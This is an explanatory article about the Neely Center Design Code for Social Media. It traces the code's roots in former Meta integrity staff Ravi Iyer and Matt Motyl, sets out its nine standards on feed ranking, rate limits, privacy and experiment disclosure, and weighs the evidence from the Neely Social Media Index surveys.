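# Matt Motyl and the Neely Center Design Code for Social Media

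## From safety work inside Meta to a public design code

The Neely Center Design Code for Social Media is a list of nine minimum standards for companies that host social interactions online. The Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making, part of the Marshall School of Business at the University of Southern California (USC), published it in autumn 2023. The center asks platforms to change how their products work, above all how they choose what people see, and does not address which posts they should take down. Ravi Iyer, the center's managing director, is the code's public lead. Matt Motyl, a social psychologist, is a senior advisor to the center and lead analyst of the Neely Social Media Index, its repeated survey of US adults about good and bad experiences on each platform. Both men used to work at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on reducing the harm its products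 did, and much of the code comes from that kind of work.

### How a feed is ranked

A person who opens Facebook could see far more posts than they have time for, so software has to put the posts in order. The usual method is engagement-based ranking. Engagement means whatever users do that a platform can count, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. For each candidate post, statistical models estimate how likely this particular user is to do each of those things. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

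score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

An example with invented numbers shows how ranking posts by predicted likes and comments can go wrong. If a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 10, a friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20. An angry accusation against a local politician, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, scores 0.34. The score doesn't measure whether readers were glad to see a post, so the accusation ranks higher even if most of its comments come from people who wish they had never seen it.

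In *We Worked On Election Integrity At Meta*, a 2024 article about their time as data scientists at Meta, Jeff Allen and Motyl wrote that people are disproportionately likely to engage with divisive and misleading posts. Rewarding attention also changes, more slowly, what people post. Iyer wrote in *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient* (2023) that publishers and politicians told the platforms that this reward was pushing them toward more polarizing and sensational material.

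The best-known case dates from January 2018, when Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, showing more posts from friends, family and groups. Allen and Motyl say that employees warned executives in internal memos that the change was producing misinformation and toxic and violent content. Facebook defended itself to employees in an autumn 2021 memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It argued that its research had linked contact with friends and family to wellbeing, that polarization in the United States began decades before social media, and that polarization has fallen in several countries with heavy social media use. These are fair points against the idea that Facebook is the main cause of national polarization, but they don't refute the narrower claim that changing the ranking weights changes which posts spread. Facebook concedes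 a mild version of that claim in the memo, acknowledging that after 2018 users were more likely to come across posts by relatives and old classmates with extreme views.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) later modeled the loop between ranking and behavior and tested it in controlled experiments. Combining personalized ranking with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarized and increased its consumption of ideologically extreme material. These results support the mechanism, though a controlled experiment is much simpler than Facebook.

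### Integrity teams and product experiments

Integrity teams are the platform staff who work to reduce harms such as misinformation, harassment and election interference. Massachi, a former engineer on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, described the job in *How to save our social media by treating it like a city* (2021). The team's members looked for features and loopholes that let a few people do a great deal of damage, and seldom ruled on single posts. For example, one person could post in 400 groups an hour for free, and a "speed bump" would lock such an account out of the feature for a while. Massachi compared content moderators, who judge posts one at a time, to traffic police on roads without lane markings or speed limits. The alternative is upstream design, which means changing the features and incentives that produce harm instead of removing harmful posts afterwards. Massachi also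 wrote that companies too often blocked this work when it conflicted with other aims, such as raising engagement.

Platforms test changes with product experiments, often called A/B tests. A platform gives a modified version of the product to some randomly chosen users, leaves everyone else with the old one and compares the two groups. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance was probably caused by the change. Iyer likens this to a clinical trial and cites two results from leaked Facebook documents. Ranking health content by engagement spread more misinformation, and removing the reward for comments and shares on political content led to fewer reports of bullying and misinformation.

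These tests can measure how readers respond to a calmer feed, but they can show very little about how publishers would respond if their incentives changed across the whole platform. If only one user in a hundred gets the calmer feed, publishers keep writing for the other ninety-nine.

### Two careers at Meta

Motyl earned a doctorate in social psychology at the University of Virginia and was a professor until Meta recruited him for its Civic Integrity team ahead of the 2020 US election. His biography in *The Research Team Goes to Brussels* (2024) says he worked mainly on recommendation algorithms that raised high-quality civic and health content and reduced the spread of harmful content. *Matt Motyl*, a profile from KGI, a Georgetown University institute, gives his rank as senior staff researcher and says he later moved to the Social Responsibility unit, where he worked on COVID-19 research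 that went to the White House Coronavirus Task Force. Tech Policy Press' *Matt Motyl* says he led work on problems including election interference, polarization and incitement to violence. He left Meta in 2023, after about four years in the industry. These short professional biographies give no figures for what his ranking work achieved.

Iyer has told his own story in more detail, chiefly in *A Design Code for Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview for Tech Policy Press. Also a social psychologist, he had studied polarization with Jonathan Haidt and helped a friend start the company Ranker before joining Facebook as a data science manager in News Feed Integrity. About six months later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was winding down its efforts on polarization. Iyer turned to areas where managers were still willing to act, such as elections and countries at risk of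 violence. Then, as a research manager, he asked users whether their idea of hate speech matched the company's, and often it did not. His last role was on the core News Feed team, which he joined after concluding that integrity staff could not fix these problems from outside it.

Iyer says that he and his colleagues there removed some of the incentives that made political posts go viral, stopped rewarding anger reactions and added surveys where people could report what they had engaged with but disliked. He says bullying, misinformation and graphic content fell measurably, but the problem was still not fixed. Rosen (2021), writing as Facebook's vice president of integrity, confirmed part of this in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. He said that from late 2019 the company phased out ranking models that promoted posts because people were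 likely to reshare and engage with them, but he gave no figures for the effect. The change covered only posts that Facebook's systems predicted to be about politics or social issues. It did not favor any political view, but it was not strictly content-neutral, because whether it applied depended on a post's subject.

Iyer was calling content moderation a dead end by March 2023, when Jurecic, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2023) interviewed him for the Lawfare podcast episode *Ravi Iyer on How to Improve Technology Through Design*. He told Hendrix that he chose the phrase with care because moderation is useful but will not achieve what society wants, since moderators face the same problems every morning. Borrowing an image from the journalist Maria Ressa, he compares moderation to scooping a glass of water from a dirty stream, cleaning it and pouring it back.

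The argument is partly about scale and partly about definitions. Iyer's 2025 article for the Psychology of Technology Institute, *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, cites an estimate of only 302 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020. In a 2024 remark in the institute's running log of its work, *Advancing technological intelligence to improve the human-technology relationship*, Iyer pointed out that a system for finding and demoting hate speech will miss "fear speech", which can do as much harm.

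### The 2020 election measures

Around the November 2020 US election, Facebook made temporary product changes that its staff called "break the glass" measures. Allen and Motyl write that feeds looked entirely different for a time, as Facebook showed credible news sources instead of whatever drew the most engagement and acted aggressively against election lies and threats. They think the measures likely played a meaningful role in protecting the election. They also say the company removed the measures before the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which people organized partly on Facebook.

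Rosen disputes the blame and, in part, the timing. Facebook limited live videos that its systems linked to the election, and automatically removed some posts before any review and on weaker evidence than usual. He wrote that Facebook turned some measures off gradually as warning signs faded and kept many in place through Inauguration Day on January 20. According to the memo from Facebook, some lasted into February, and the company permanently stopped recommending civic, political and new groups. Both Rosen's account and that of Allen and Motyl can be true, since neither rules out that Facebook ended some measures and kept others. Settling the matter would take a dated list of the measures, which neither side gives.

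The code grew out of a disagreement over whether such measures should be temporary. In the memo, Facebook called them "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighborhood, since they also held back a lot of ordinary content. The company has kept to that view. Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022) describes time-bound steps, such as reducing how often people can forward a message, which the company ends once the risk subsides. Iyer told Hendrix that people would ask why the measures were not on all the time, and that the code reflects those that worked best in elections and crises.

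The objection applies more strongly to deleting posts on weak suspicion, which is hard to defend in a quiet month, than to capping how often one account can post. Most people never come near such a cap, and Meta's *Designing for safety and integrity in social technologies* already recommends rate limits to designers as ordinary practice.

### Drafting the code

After leaving Meta, Iyer joined the Neely Center, whose director was a professor he had once worked with. The ideas came out piecemeal during 2023. The log of the Psychology of Technology Institute, a sister organization that the center supports, lists an April paper on algorithms and polarization, written with colleagues at Berkeley and the peacebuilding group Build Up, and a July article on opening company experiments to outside review. In June, Iyer proposed "building codes" for social media, an analogy he credits to the Center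 for Humane Technology. Society holds builders responsible for problems if they used flammable materials, though not for everything that goes wrong in a building.

According to its announcement, the Neely Center then drafted the code from product work inside companies and outside studies, and revised it after comments from technologists, academics and civil society groups. The influence of that consultation is clearest in the part on children. Iyer thought Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code had made features such as infinite scroll and autoplay less prominent for young users, and he wanted to keep that gain. But estimating a user's age raises privacy concerns and produces mistakes. He told Hendrix that most people he consulted could accept device-based protection, in which a parent buys a child's phone and apps learn only that the phone is a child's. Free-speech groups also gave advice,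 though few had signed by then.

On September 26, 2023, Iyer presented the code in the first talk of a series run by the Prosocial Design Network, according to the Psychology of Technology Institute. The code was public by October 29, when Hendrix's interview appeared. The Neely Center called it a minimum, took no position on whether platforms should adopt it voluntarily or under law, and said it suited large platforms better than small ones. On its form for signatories, the center describes the code as a "carefully balanced consensus" and says it is not actively seeking edits.

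The first signatories, as the Neely Center listed them by type, were:

- academics from USC, New York University, Notre Dame, Berkeley, Brown and Yale
- the authors Jonathan Haidt and Charles Montgomery
- civil society groups, including Build Up, the Center for Humane Technology and the Tech Justice Law Project
- technologists with experience at small companies (Pebble, Ranker, Sparkable) and large ones (Twitter, Facebook, Google)

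Iyer also named Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal documents, and the groups New Public and Search for Common Ground. The list is respectable but not independent, and the signatures show that people who already knew this work could agree on a text. USC is the center's own university, the Psychology of Technology Institute also signed, Iyer helped start Ranker, and Haidt has worked with him since 2007.

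The center's announcement does not name Motyl. USC Marshall's launch notice credits "Neely Center scholars" and quotes only Iyer. Neither document shows that Motyl helped write the code or signed it. His documented involvement consists of the survey, which the center had launched that July, and his later public arguments for similar ideas.

### What outsiders can check

Iyer told Hendrix that every effort he had seen to rank by quality had produced a positive outcome. Nobody outside the companies can test that claim, because outsiders don't know how many such experiments ran, for how long, or what counted as positive. The leaked documents contain real results, but only those that someone chose to copy.

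*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) is somewhat better evidence than one man's memory because it draws on testimony from several companies. Eighteen people, including representatives of seven major platforms, spent a day testing 20 propositions against their experience. They agreed that signals other than engagement had much unrealized potential, but that poor or scarce data made them hard to use at scale. However, the Neely Center co-sponsored the paper, and it came out after the code.

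Academics have had one good opportunity to study Meta from the inside. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) introduced the first four of as many as sixteen studies that academics ran with the company. In one, the researchers switched users to a chronological feed for three months. According to Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023), those users saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not detectably change. This is evidence against simply switching off the algorithm, which the code's backers do not propose. It also weakens the claim that feed ranking polarizes individuals, at least over three months.

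The study ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and for part of that time Facebook was using its stricter emergency ranking. During those weeks, the feed used for comparison was not Facebook's ordinary one, and the published paper had not made that clear. A team led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out the overlap, as described in India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook’s Algorithm and Election Misinformation*.

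Outsiders now have less access to everyday platform data. Motyl complained in 2024 that Meta was closing CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking which news its platforms amplified, and that X, formerly Twitter, was charging about $500,000 a year for less data than it once gave away. Such data can show outsiders which posts spread. To learn what would have spread under a different ranking, they need the company's experiments, and the code includes a call for platforms to publish them.

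## What the design code asks platforms to do

The call to publish experiments comes last in a list of nine standards, which Schirch (2025) reprints in *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance*. Schirch wrote that report for the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, which counts the Neely Center among its founding members. In paraphrase, the standards ask companies that host social interactions online to:

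1. Let users say easily what they do and don't want to see, and follow these expressed preferences even when the users' behavior points the other way.
2. Replace engagement-based ranking with ranking by quality as users perceive it, especially on sensitive topics.
3. Give priority in public distribution to accounts that a varied set of users explicitly know and trust.
4. Let users opt out of features that raise revenue by encouraging more use, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Make the opt-out the default for minors, and give everyone tools to limit their use.
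5. Set transparent, sensible rate limits for new, untrusted users on functions that can target or influence other people.
6. Make privacy the default in any situation involving minors, and wherever a significant number of users expect it.
7. Prohibit the public distribution of sexually explicit content depicting people who have not explicitly given permission.
8. Provide device-based parental controls with appropriate defaults for minors. The controls should cover any online activity that many different kinds of parents think is risky.
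9. Publish experiment results on outcomes of interest to society for any meaningful design decision.

The list contains no numbers. The best guide to the working details is the Minnesota Attorney General's *Report on Emerging Technology and Its Effects on Youth Well-Being* (2024), which Iyer helped research and write. Several of its recommendations match the code almost word for word. But the report was meant to advise legislators, so its thresholds are one way to carry out the code, not part of it.

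### Ranking by what users say they want

The standards on ranking are based on doubt that users' behavior shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms are wrong to assume it does. If so, even a company that wanted its users to be happy would misread them. According to a leaked Meta report that the Minnesota Attorney General cites, more than 70% of Facebook users regularly saw something they wanted to see less of, most of them within five minutes of starting to scroll.

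To follow expressed preferences, a platform needs a control that people will notice and a ranking system that applies their choices. Facebook began rolling out "show more" and "show less" options in 2022. If someone taps "show less" on diet videos and then watches three more to the end, the feed should still show fewer of them. The Minnesota Attorney General would let platforms keep counting likes and clearly positive comments, since both express approval, but not viewing time or comments in general, because people often watch and argue with things they dislike.

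Most people never touch such controls, so ranking by quality depends on surveys. The platform asks a sample of users whether a post was worthwhile, then trains a model on their answers to predict what each user would say about every other post. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and a co-author of the 2024 paper on non-engagement signals, pointed out in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that predicting a survey answer takes the same technology as predicting a click.

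An invented example shows how much depends on the weight a platform gives to quality. Suppose post A has a 0.30 chance of engagement and a 0.20 chance that the user would call it worthwhile, while post B has chances of 0.12 and 0.60. Engagement puts A first and quality puts B first. If w is the weight on quality, a combined score is:

score = (1 − w) × P(engagement) + w × P(worthwhile)

A then scores 0.30 − 0.10w and B scores 0.12 + 0.48w. The scores are equal when w = 0.18 / 0.58, so B overtakes A once quality has more than about 31% of the weight. A platform that gave quality 10% of the weight could truthfully say it ranks by quality, but A would still score 0.29 to B's 0.17.

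This is harder with little survey data, because a conservative model will then keep its predictions close to the average. It might give A a 0.35 chance of being worthwhile and B a 0.45 chance, in which case B would rank higher only if quality had more than about 64% of the weight. The code's recommendation that platforms replace engagement altogether removes the need to choose a weight, but it makes the ranking depend entirely on the survey model.

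The code is firmest about engagement-based ranking on sensitive topics, which someone has to define. Convergence's *Blueprint for Action* (2023), from a politically mixed working group, contains very similar standards and lets users decide which topics are sensitive, giving politics, religion, race and sexuality as examples. The Minnesota Attorney General also starts with what users consider sensitive, and adds anything that minors post or that depicts minors. If the definition proves unworkable, the fallback is to ban engagement-based ranking for all topics.

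The standard on trusted accounts targets small groups that manipulate what everyone else sees. The Minnesota version defines "varied" users as people whose histories on the platform differ at least a little. The bar is deliberately low because requiring universal trust would stifle dissent. Each platform would publish its own definition and explain how its algorithms use it. The Integrity Institute's *Right Size Visibility* similarly recommends limiting how widely an account's posts can spread based on how much the platform trusts the account.

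Reputation systems have known weaknesses. When Iyer cited Reddit's voting system as a model in 2023, readers replied that people can open new accounts at will and that organized groups can vote down someone they dislike. Requiring approval from varied users makes such group voting less effective, but honest newcomers still start with little reach.

### What counts as quality

Iyer told Hendrix in 2023 that there was no established best practice for measuring users' perceptions of quality. YouTube has asked users whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading, and Facebook has asked whether a post was good for the world. A comedy clip could score well on one question and badly on another, so whoever writes the survey has a good deal of influence over the feed.

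The timing of the question matters too. The dating app Hinge has a feature called "We Met", which asks people after a date how it went. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) offers it as a promising model because it records the outcome users wanted from the app. Social media has few outcomes as clear as a good date. In *Long Term User Value* (2025), KGI suggests watching for significant numbers of users who regret their time on a platform. It also suggests having small groups of users deliberate at length about what the ranking should aim for, and applying their conclusions to everyone.

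The small X that Facebook and Instagram put on posts is an easier signal to collect. Stray told Hendrix that only 1% or 2% of people use most controls, but that use of the X is considerably higher. Pressing it also correlates strongly with users' survey answers about the same post. It is best at detecting posts that people reject, and much less useful for identifying which of the remaining posts they would call worthwhile.

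### The evidence on ranking by quality

To get around company secrecy, participants in the workshop behind the 2024 paper spoke off the record. The authors published only the propositions the group had agreed on and the public evidence for each, including leaked Facebook documents.

Some of their findings favor ranking by engagement. According to Stray, it keeps people coming back over the long term, and someone who returns to a product for years is probably getting something out of it. There is usually a trade-off between engagement and quality, but the group also found cases in which quality fell when a platform stopped ranking by engagement. The chronological feed tested during the 2020 election is consistent with those cases, since it showed people more untrustworthy content.

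The most useful evidence on the cost to the business is a 2019 Facebook experiment called the Minimum Integrity Holdout. Facebook tested a feed without its quality signals, such as predictions of clickbait and of how authoritative a source was. Stray said people used the platform less without them. Iyer added that quality signals reduced engagement at first and that the gain took two years to appear. (He reverses this at one point in the transcript, but the rest of his answer makes the meaning clear.) He thinks companies hold back because few managers will accept a definite loss now for an uncertain benefit later.

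The holdout experiment is good evidence that quality signals can be worthwhile for platforms, but the code calls for signals of quality as users perceive it, and many of the signals platforms use are of a different kind. Google pays raters to judge search results against long written guidelines, and Facebook has used scores from professional raters. The experiment doesn't show whether users' own judgments would work as well as those of trained raters.

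The group found more agreement on politics. Two other platforms at the workshop said that they, like Facebook, had removed some engagement signals from the ranking of civic posts. Those two are unnamed because the discussion was off the record, so outsiders can check only Facebook's case. Another proposition was that approval from people who usually disagree is often a sign of quality. Twitter's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, already works on that principle.

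A field study by Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) comes closer to testing the gap between behavior and preference. They distinguish interest from tolerance, which includes clicking on a product without buying it or half-watching a video. On e-commerce and short-video platforms, tolerant behavior was associated with declining activity. When they tried simple ways to treat tolerance differently from interest on a live platform, more users stayed and people wasted less effort. This supports the idea that clicks can be a misleading measure, even for commercial purposes. It doesn't show that such a change would make political posts more accurate or civil, which is much of what the code's backers hope for.

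### Limits on use and on reach

Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points where a person might stop. The concern is compulsive use, especially when it cuts into sleep. In a Common Sense Media study that the Minnesota Attorney General cites, 59% of teenagers used their phones between midnight and 5 a.m. on school nights, for a median of 20 minutes.

*Preventing Unwanted Experiences*, a set of slides for Minnesota bill HF 4400 hosted by the Minnesota House of Representatives, gives a fuller list of features to switch off for children. It includes infinite scroll, autoplay, non-urgent notifications and visible like counts. The evidence for hiding like counts is modest. Instagram hid them from a random sample of users and found that displaying them raised negative social comparison by 2%.

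For adults, the code offers only an opt-out. One lesson of the Minnesota Attorney General's review of earlier laws was that opt-outs generally have not worked. Few people change their settings, so this standard would protect minors, who are opted out by default, much more than adults.

Rate limits deal with accounts that harass strangers, flood comment threads or send invitations in bulk. A limit can be hard, blocking any action above the cap, or soft, reducing the effect of each extra action. The Minnesota Attorney General suggests a cap that would cover about 90% of users' behavior and that platforms would lift for trusted users who show a need. Platforms would also disclose the caps and how they compare with normal use.

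The slides for HF 4400 propose a stricter limit for newcomers, who could do no more than the median user. About half of existing users do more than that, so the cap would restrict many harmless people. Established users would start to lose influence once they went more than two standard deviations above the median. Heavy users inflate the standard deviation, so this threshold can be very high. If 99 people send 5 messages a day and one sends 1,000, the threshold is about 203 messages, forty times the normal amount. The 90% rule avoids both the overly strict cap on newcomers and the inflated threshold for established users.

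### Privacy and consent

Public profiles and open inboxes let strangers find and contact children. In internal research at Meta, one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had experienced unwanted sexual advances. The bill slides list specific settings for privacy by default. Accounts and posts would be hidden from the public, and messages could come only from friends or friends of friends. Only friends could see a user's location, and nobody could forward the user's posts. Users could change these settings at any time, but platforms could not pressure them to.

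The slides acknowledge that private defaults make it harder for a network to grow, but cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 33% of teenage girls said public accounts had a negative effect and 22% said they had a positive one. The Minnesota Attorney General would also apply the new defaults to existing users who had never changed their settings. Otherwise, the defaults would protect only new users.

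The code would require platforms to get permission before a sexual image goes public. At present, a victim typically has to find the image and report it, by which time other people have seen it. The Minnesota Attorney General says generative AI makes the change urgent, citing students who made fake nude pictures of their classmates. In 2023, Iyer suggested one way to do this, accepting sexual imagery only from people who had come forward as porn actors. A platform would still have to confirm that the person giving permission is the person in the picture.

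### Protection set on the device

Most protections for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. In *How Apple, Google, and Microsoft Can Help Parents Protect Children* (2024), Iyer explains how apps could get this information from the device instead of estimating a user's age:

1. A parent sets up a child's phone or switches on parental controls.
2. The operating system marks the device as needing extra protection.
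3. It passes that mark, and nothing else about the child, to every social media app on the phone.
4. Each app applies its protective settings, including a feed that doesn't rank by engagement and a block on contact from strangers.
5. The parent can switch some or all of the protections off.

Iyer calls this "device-based age verification", although it records a parent's decision rather than verifying anyone's age. This lets parents consider their child's maturity. Adults who don't want the protections would notice no change. Apple, Google and Microsoft supply the operating systems for most devices, so these three companies could introduce it almost everywhere.

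The method fails when a child uses an adult's phone or when parents never switch on the controls. The Minnesota Attorney General's proposal to let young people request the protections themselves partly addresses the problem of shared devices. For unsupervised children, who may need the most help, the proposed alternative is to make the stricter settings the default for everyone.

### Publishing the experiments

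Platforms already run experiments constantly, so the new work would mainly be choosing and releasing results. The Minnesota Attorney General wants the law to specify which types of decisions it covers, such as a change in what a feed optimizes for, and which harms companies must report. Specifying these helps protect trade secrets. It also keeps companies from avoiding disclosure by no longer measuring users' bad experiences, as they could if they only had to publish what they measured.

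Later proposals rely less on the companies' good faith. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Iyer, wrote *Designing Technology Remedies* for courts and litigators. They recommend universal holdout experiments, which withhold a whole set of changes from one group of users. They also recommend independently run user surveys and an outside monitor with the power to audit. The code has no outside monitor, so a company could comply by publishing only its more flattering results.

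### Four objections

When it announced the code, the Neely Center replied to four criticisms, including that the code does too little. The center says the code is a minimum and that most signatories want more. That reply is fair as far as scope goes. If anything, Schirch underrates the code by placing it in the lowest of five tiers, among measures that leave the advertising business alone, since replacing engagement-based ranking would affect that business. The code's more serious weakness is its use of words such as "sensible", "meaningful" and "appropriate", which let a company claim that it already complies. Iyer made the same complaint about companies' own proposals, telling Hendrix they were often too vague to hold anyone to.

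The center responds to fears of unconstitutional mandates by noting that the code does not favor either voluntary adoption or legislation. That resolves the concern for the code itself, but not for any statute based on it. The Minnesota Attorney General is more candid, conceding that a focus on design could still lead to First Amendment challenges and that even a ban on all engagement-based ranking would improve a law's chances of surviving them but not guarantee it.

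Other critics don't trust anyone to judge content neutrally. The center calls the changes "content agnostic", which is accurate for rate limits, autoplay and most privacy settings. There are two exceptions. The ban on sexual images without consent depends on what an image shows, and special treatment for sensitive topics requires a system that sorts posts by subject, which will sometimes make mistakes. Neither standard requires anyone to decide which political opinions are acceptable, which is probably what worries these critics most. The Minnesota fallback would remove the second exception by treating all topics the same.

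The center says that the code suits large platforms better than small ones, because large platforms more often lack the social forces that restrain people offline. The nine standards set no size threshold, however. A small company can easily cap friend requests or turn off autoplay, but training a model on survey answers or running a long experiment takes many users, and Stray said that smaller platforms often lack that kind of experimental knowledge. Schirch argues that a common baseline would help responsible small companies by stopping large ones from undercutting them. That is plausible for the easier standards, but a small platform would probably need an exemption or shared research for those on ranking and experiments.

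## Motyl's surveys and public arguments since 2023

Motyl leads the analysis of the Neely Social Media Index, which asks people several times a year what they have seen on social media. Such surveys give outsiders some evidence until platforms publish their experiments. Motyl has also argued in public for many of the changes the code recommends, though his main survey reports and his articles on elections and transparency don't name it.

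### How the index works

The survey method comes from social media companies. Meta ran a survey called TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"), which measured how many Facebook and Instagram users had encountered bullying, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes the survey, drawing on leaked documents. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) explains that the Neely Center took questions companies had already used and asked them about each platform separately, which lets outsiders compare companies.

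The respondents belong to the Understanding America Study, a standing panel that the Neely Center describes as nationally representative. The first wave ran from March to May 2023, with a sample of 1,965 according to the Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023). The center returns to the panel every few months. People answer four main questions about each service they use, all covering the past 28 days:

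- Did they witness or experience something there that affected them negatively?
- Did they see content they would consider bad for the world, such as misleading, hateful or unnecessarily divisive material?
- Did they experience a meaningful connection with others?
- Did they learn something useful, or something that helped them understand an important subject?

Respondents to the question about content that is bad for the world decide for themselves what qualifies, so two people can object to opposite posts and both answer yes. The center doesn't have to define harm, but a person who saw one bad post counts the same as a person who saw fifty.

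Small platforms are harder to measure than large ones. About 15.5% of US adults now use Reddit, which would be roughly 305 people in a sample of 1,965. If a quarter of them reported a bad experience, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 305) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percentage points

The survey could easily miss a real improvement of three points. After the first repeat of the survey, *How Have Social Media Experiences Changed from March-September 2023* reported very few significant changes and announced that the center would collect larger samples, quarterly instead of monthly.

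### What people reported

In the first wave, 30% of Twitter users said they had seen content on Twitter that was bad for the world. Bloomberg cited the figure in a July 2023 article about Twitter's trouble winning back advertisers. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute, Twitter's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, dismissed the data in the article as incorrect, misleading and outdated.

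Facebook and X then seemed to diverge. In *What on social media is bad for the world?*, Motyl (2024) compared the first survey wave with one that ended in February 2024. The share of Facebook users who reported seeing content that was bad for the world had fallen significantly, though it was still higher than on any platform except X. On X the share had risen slightly, and significantly more users said that content there raised the risk of violence. Across all platforms, one in three US adults reported seeing content that was bad for the world, fewer than a year earlier but more than in the previous wave.

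That post gives the same four percentages, from 22.7% down to 16.5%, for the topics of the bad content and for the effects people feared from it, so one set was presumably copied by mistake.

Motyl's other reports from 2024 were more mixed. In April, he wrote in *Designing Tomorrow*, the institute's newsletter, that users of Nextdoor, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit had reported fewer negative experiences than a year before. In July, he found that the overall rate of meaningful connection had barely changed in 15 months, while the gap between the most and least educated groups had grown from 27.8% to 34.2%.

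The newest wave that Motyl has reported on ran from October 14, 2024 to January 4, 2025. Motyl writes in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* that 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users in that wave reported seeing content that was bad for the world. These were still the two highest rates among 16 services, but neither differed significantly from the 2023 baseline, although Facebook's had shown a significant fall in February 2024.

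Reports of positive experiences changed more. Significantly more people reported meaningful connections on WhatsApp, FaceTime, Snapchat, Instagram and text messaging. The share of Reddit users who said they had learned something useful or important caught up with YouTube's 50.9%.

Other surveys support parts of this. X lost more than a quarter of its US adult users over the period, while Facebook also declined and Reddit grew. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, found the same trends in the American National Election Studies, a separate survey. A Polish survey that Motyl's newsletter shared in August 2024 also ranked X and Facebook highest for negative experiences. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking of platforms is peculiar to one American panel, but it doesn't explain why any platform got better or worse.

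### Trends and causes

Motyl attributed the early fall on Facebook to Meta's removal of its News tab and its demotion of political posts. He may be right, but the index has no comparison group of Facebook users who kept the old product through the same months. Companies can create one. In 2020, Instagram compared its users with a holdout group and found that recent product changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. Companies can therefore use survey questions much like the center's to measure cause and effect if they ask them within an experiment.

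Without one, several other explanations are possible. For example, a platform's users may change even if the platform doesn't. Suppose 33 of 100 users report bad content, and then 25 leave, including 15 of the 33. Only 18 of the remaining 75 would report it, so the rate would drop from 33% to 24% without any change to the product. X did lose about a quarter of its users. Its remaining audience also became more conservative, according to a later analysis by Motyl, summarized by Fast (2025) in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*.

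News also matters, since the latest wave overlapped with a presidential election. Respondents might learn that saying yes brings more questions, and start saying no. Motyl thought this highly unlikely, partly because the declines were concentrated on platforms that had launched major product changes. But email, which has no engagement-ranked feed to redesign, was the only other service with a significant decline in early 2024.

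Finally, some changes will look significant by chance. Sixteen services and four questions give 64 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would be significant even if nothing had changed. In the January 2025 data, roughly ten changes on the positive questions were significant, which is hard to explain by chance. Only one of the 32 comparisons on negative experiences was significant, a decline in personal bad experiences on Nextdoor. The index is therefore much stronger evidence that people found more of value online than that they encountered less harm.

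Nathanael Fast, the Neely Center's director, has been more confident than Motyl. In USC Marshall's *Neely Center Efforts Turn Design Codes into Policy*, from 2024, Fast said the indices had "already started to see the improvements" that occur when companies change their designs. Motyl wrote in 2025 that he could not isolate the causes of the improvements, although he thought it reasonable to presume that pressure from advertisers, lawsuits and regulators had played a part. If Motyl's guess about Facebook is correct, the improvement there came from demoting a whole subject, which the code does not ask for.

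Even so, the index is useful. Gordon Strause, Nextdoor's director of community, said it gave outside support to points he had been making inside the company. Motyl says the team has presented its data and methods to the European Commission, regulators in Britain and Australia, and members of the US Senate.

### Fixing feeds before elections

Allen and Motyl published their article on June 5, 2024, days before elections to the European Parliament. They blamed election disinformation mainly on the algorithms that choose what people see, and named engagement-based ranking and accounts with unverified identities as two weaknesses. Their objection to engagement-based ranking also appears in the code, but identity checks are not among its recommendations.

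As a remedy, they proposed using the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large platforms. They wrote that the EU cannot use the act to order a particular fix, but can demand evidence about what an algorithm optimizes for and how far harmful content spreads, and can fine a company up to 6% of its global revenue. They wanted "safe by default" to be the rule in upcoming elections in the United States and Britain, and thought platforms needed encouragement, compulsion or both.

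A month earlier, on May 2, Motyl had spoken at the Internet Archive in San Francisco on a panel about fixing algorithmic feeds. Jay Baxter of Twitter was also a panelist, Iyer moderated, and the Neely Center co-hosted the event. Of Motyl's recorded public appearances, this one comes closest to directly promoting the code, but the institute's notice of it doesn't mention the code or summarize what he said.

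Iyer and Motyl responded differently to Meta's changes of January 2025. Iyer urged people to look past moderation to the product changes. Motyl headlined the January 18 post in his newsletter, *Unmoderated Insights*, "Fixing the Web by... giving up (at Meta)?" and accused the company in the subtitle of trashing fact-checking, content moderation and user safety. He evidently considered the loss of moderation serious in itself. That is compatible with the code, which doesn't ask platforms to stop moderating, but it differs from the view that moderation is a dead end.

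### Transparency or mandated design

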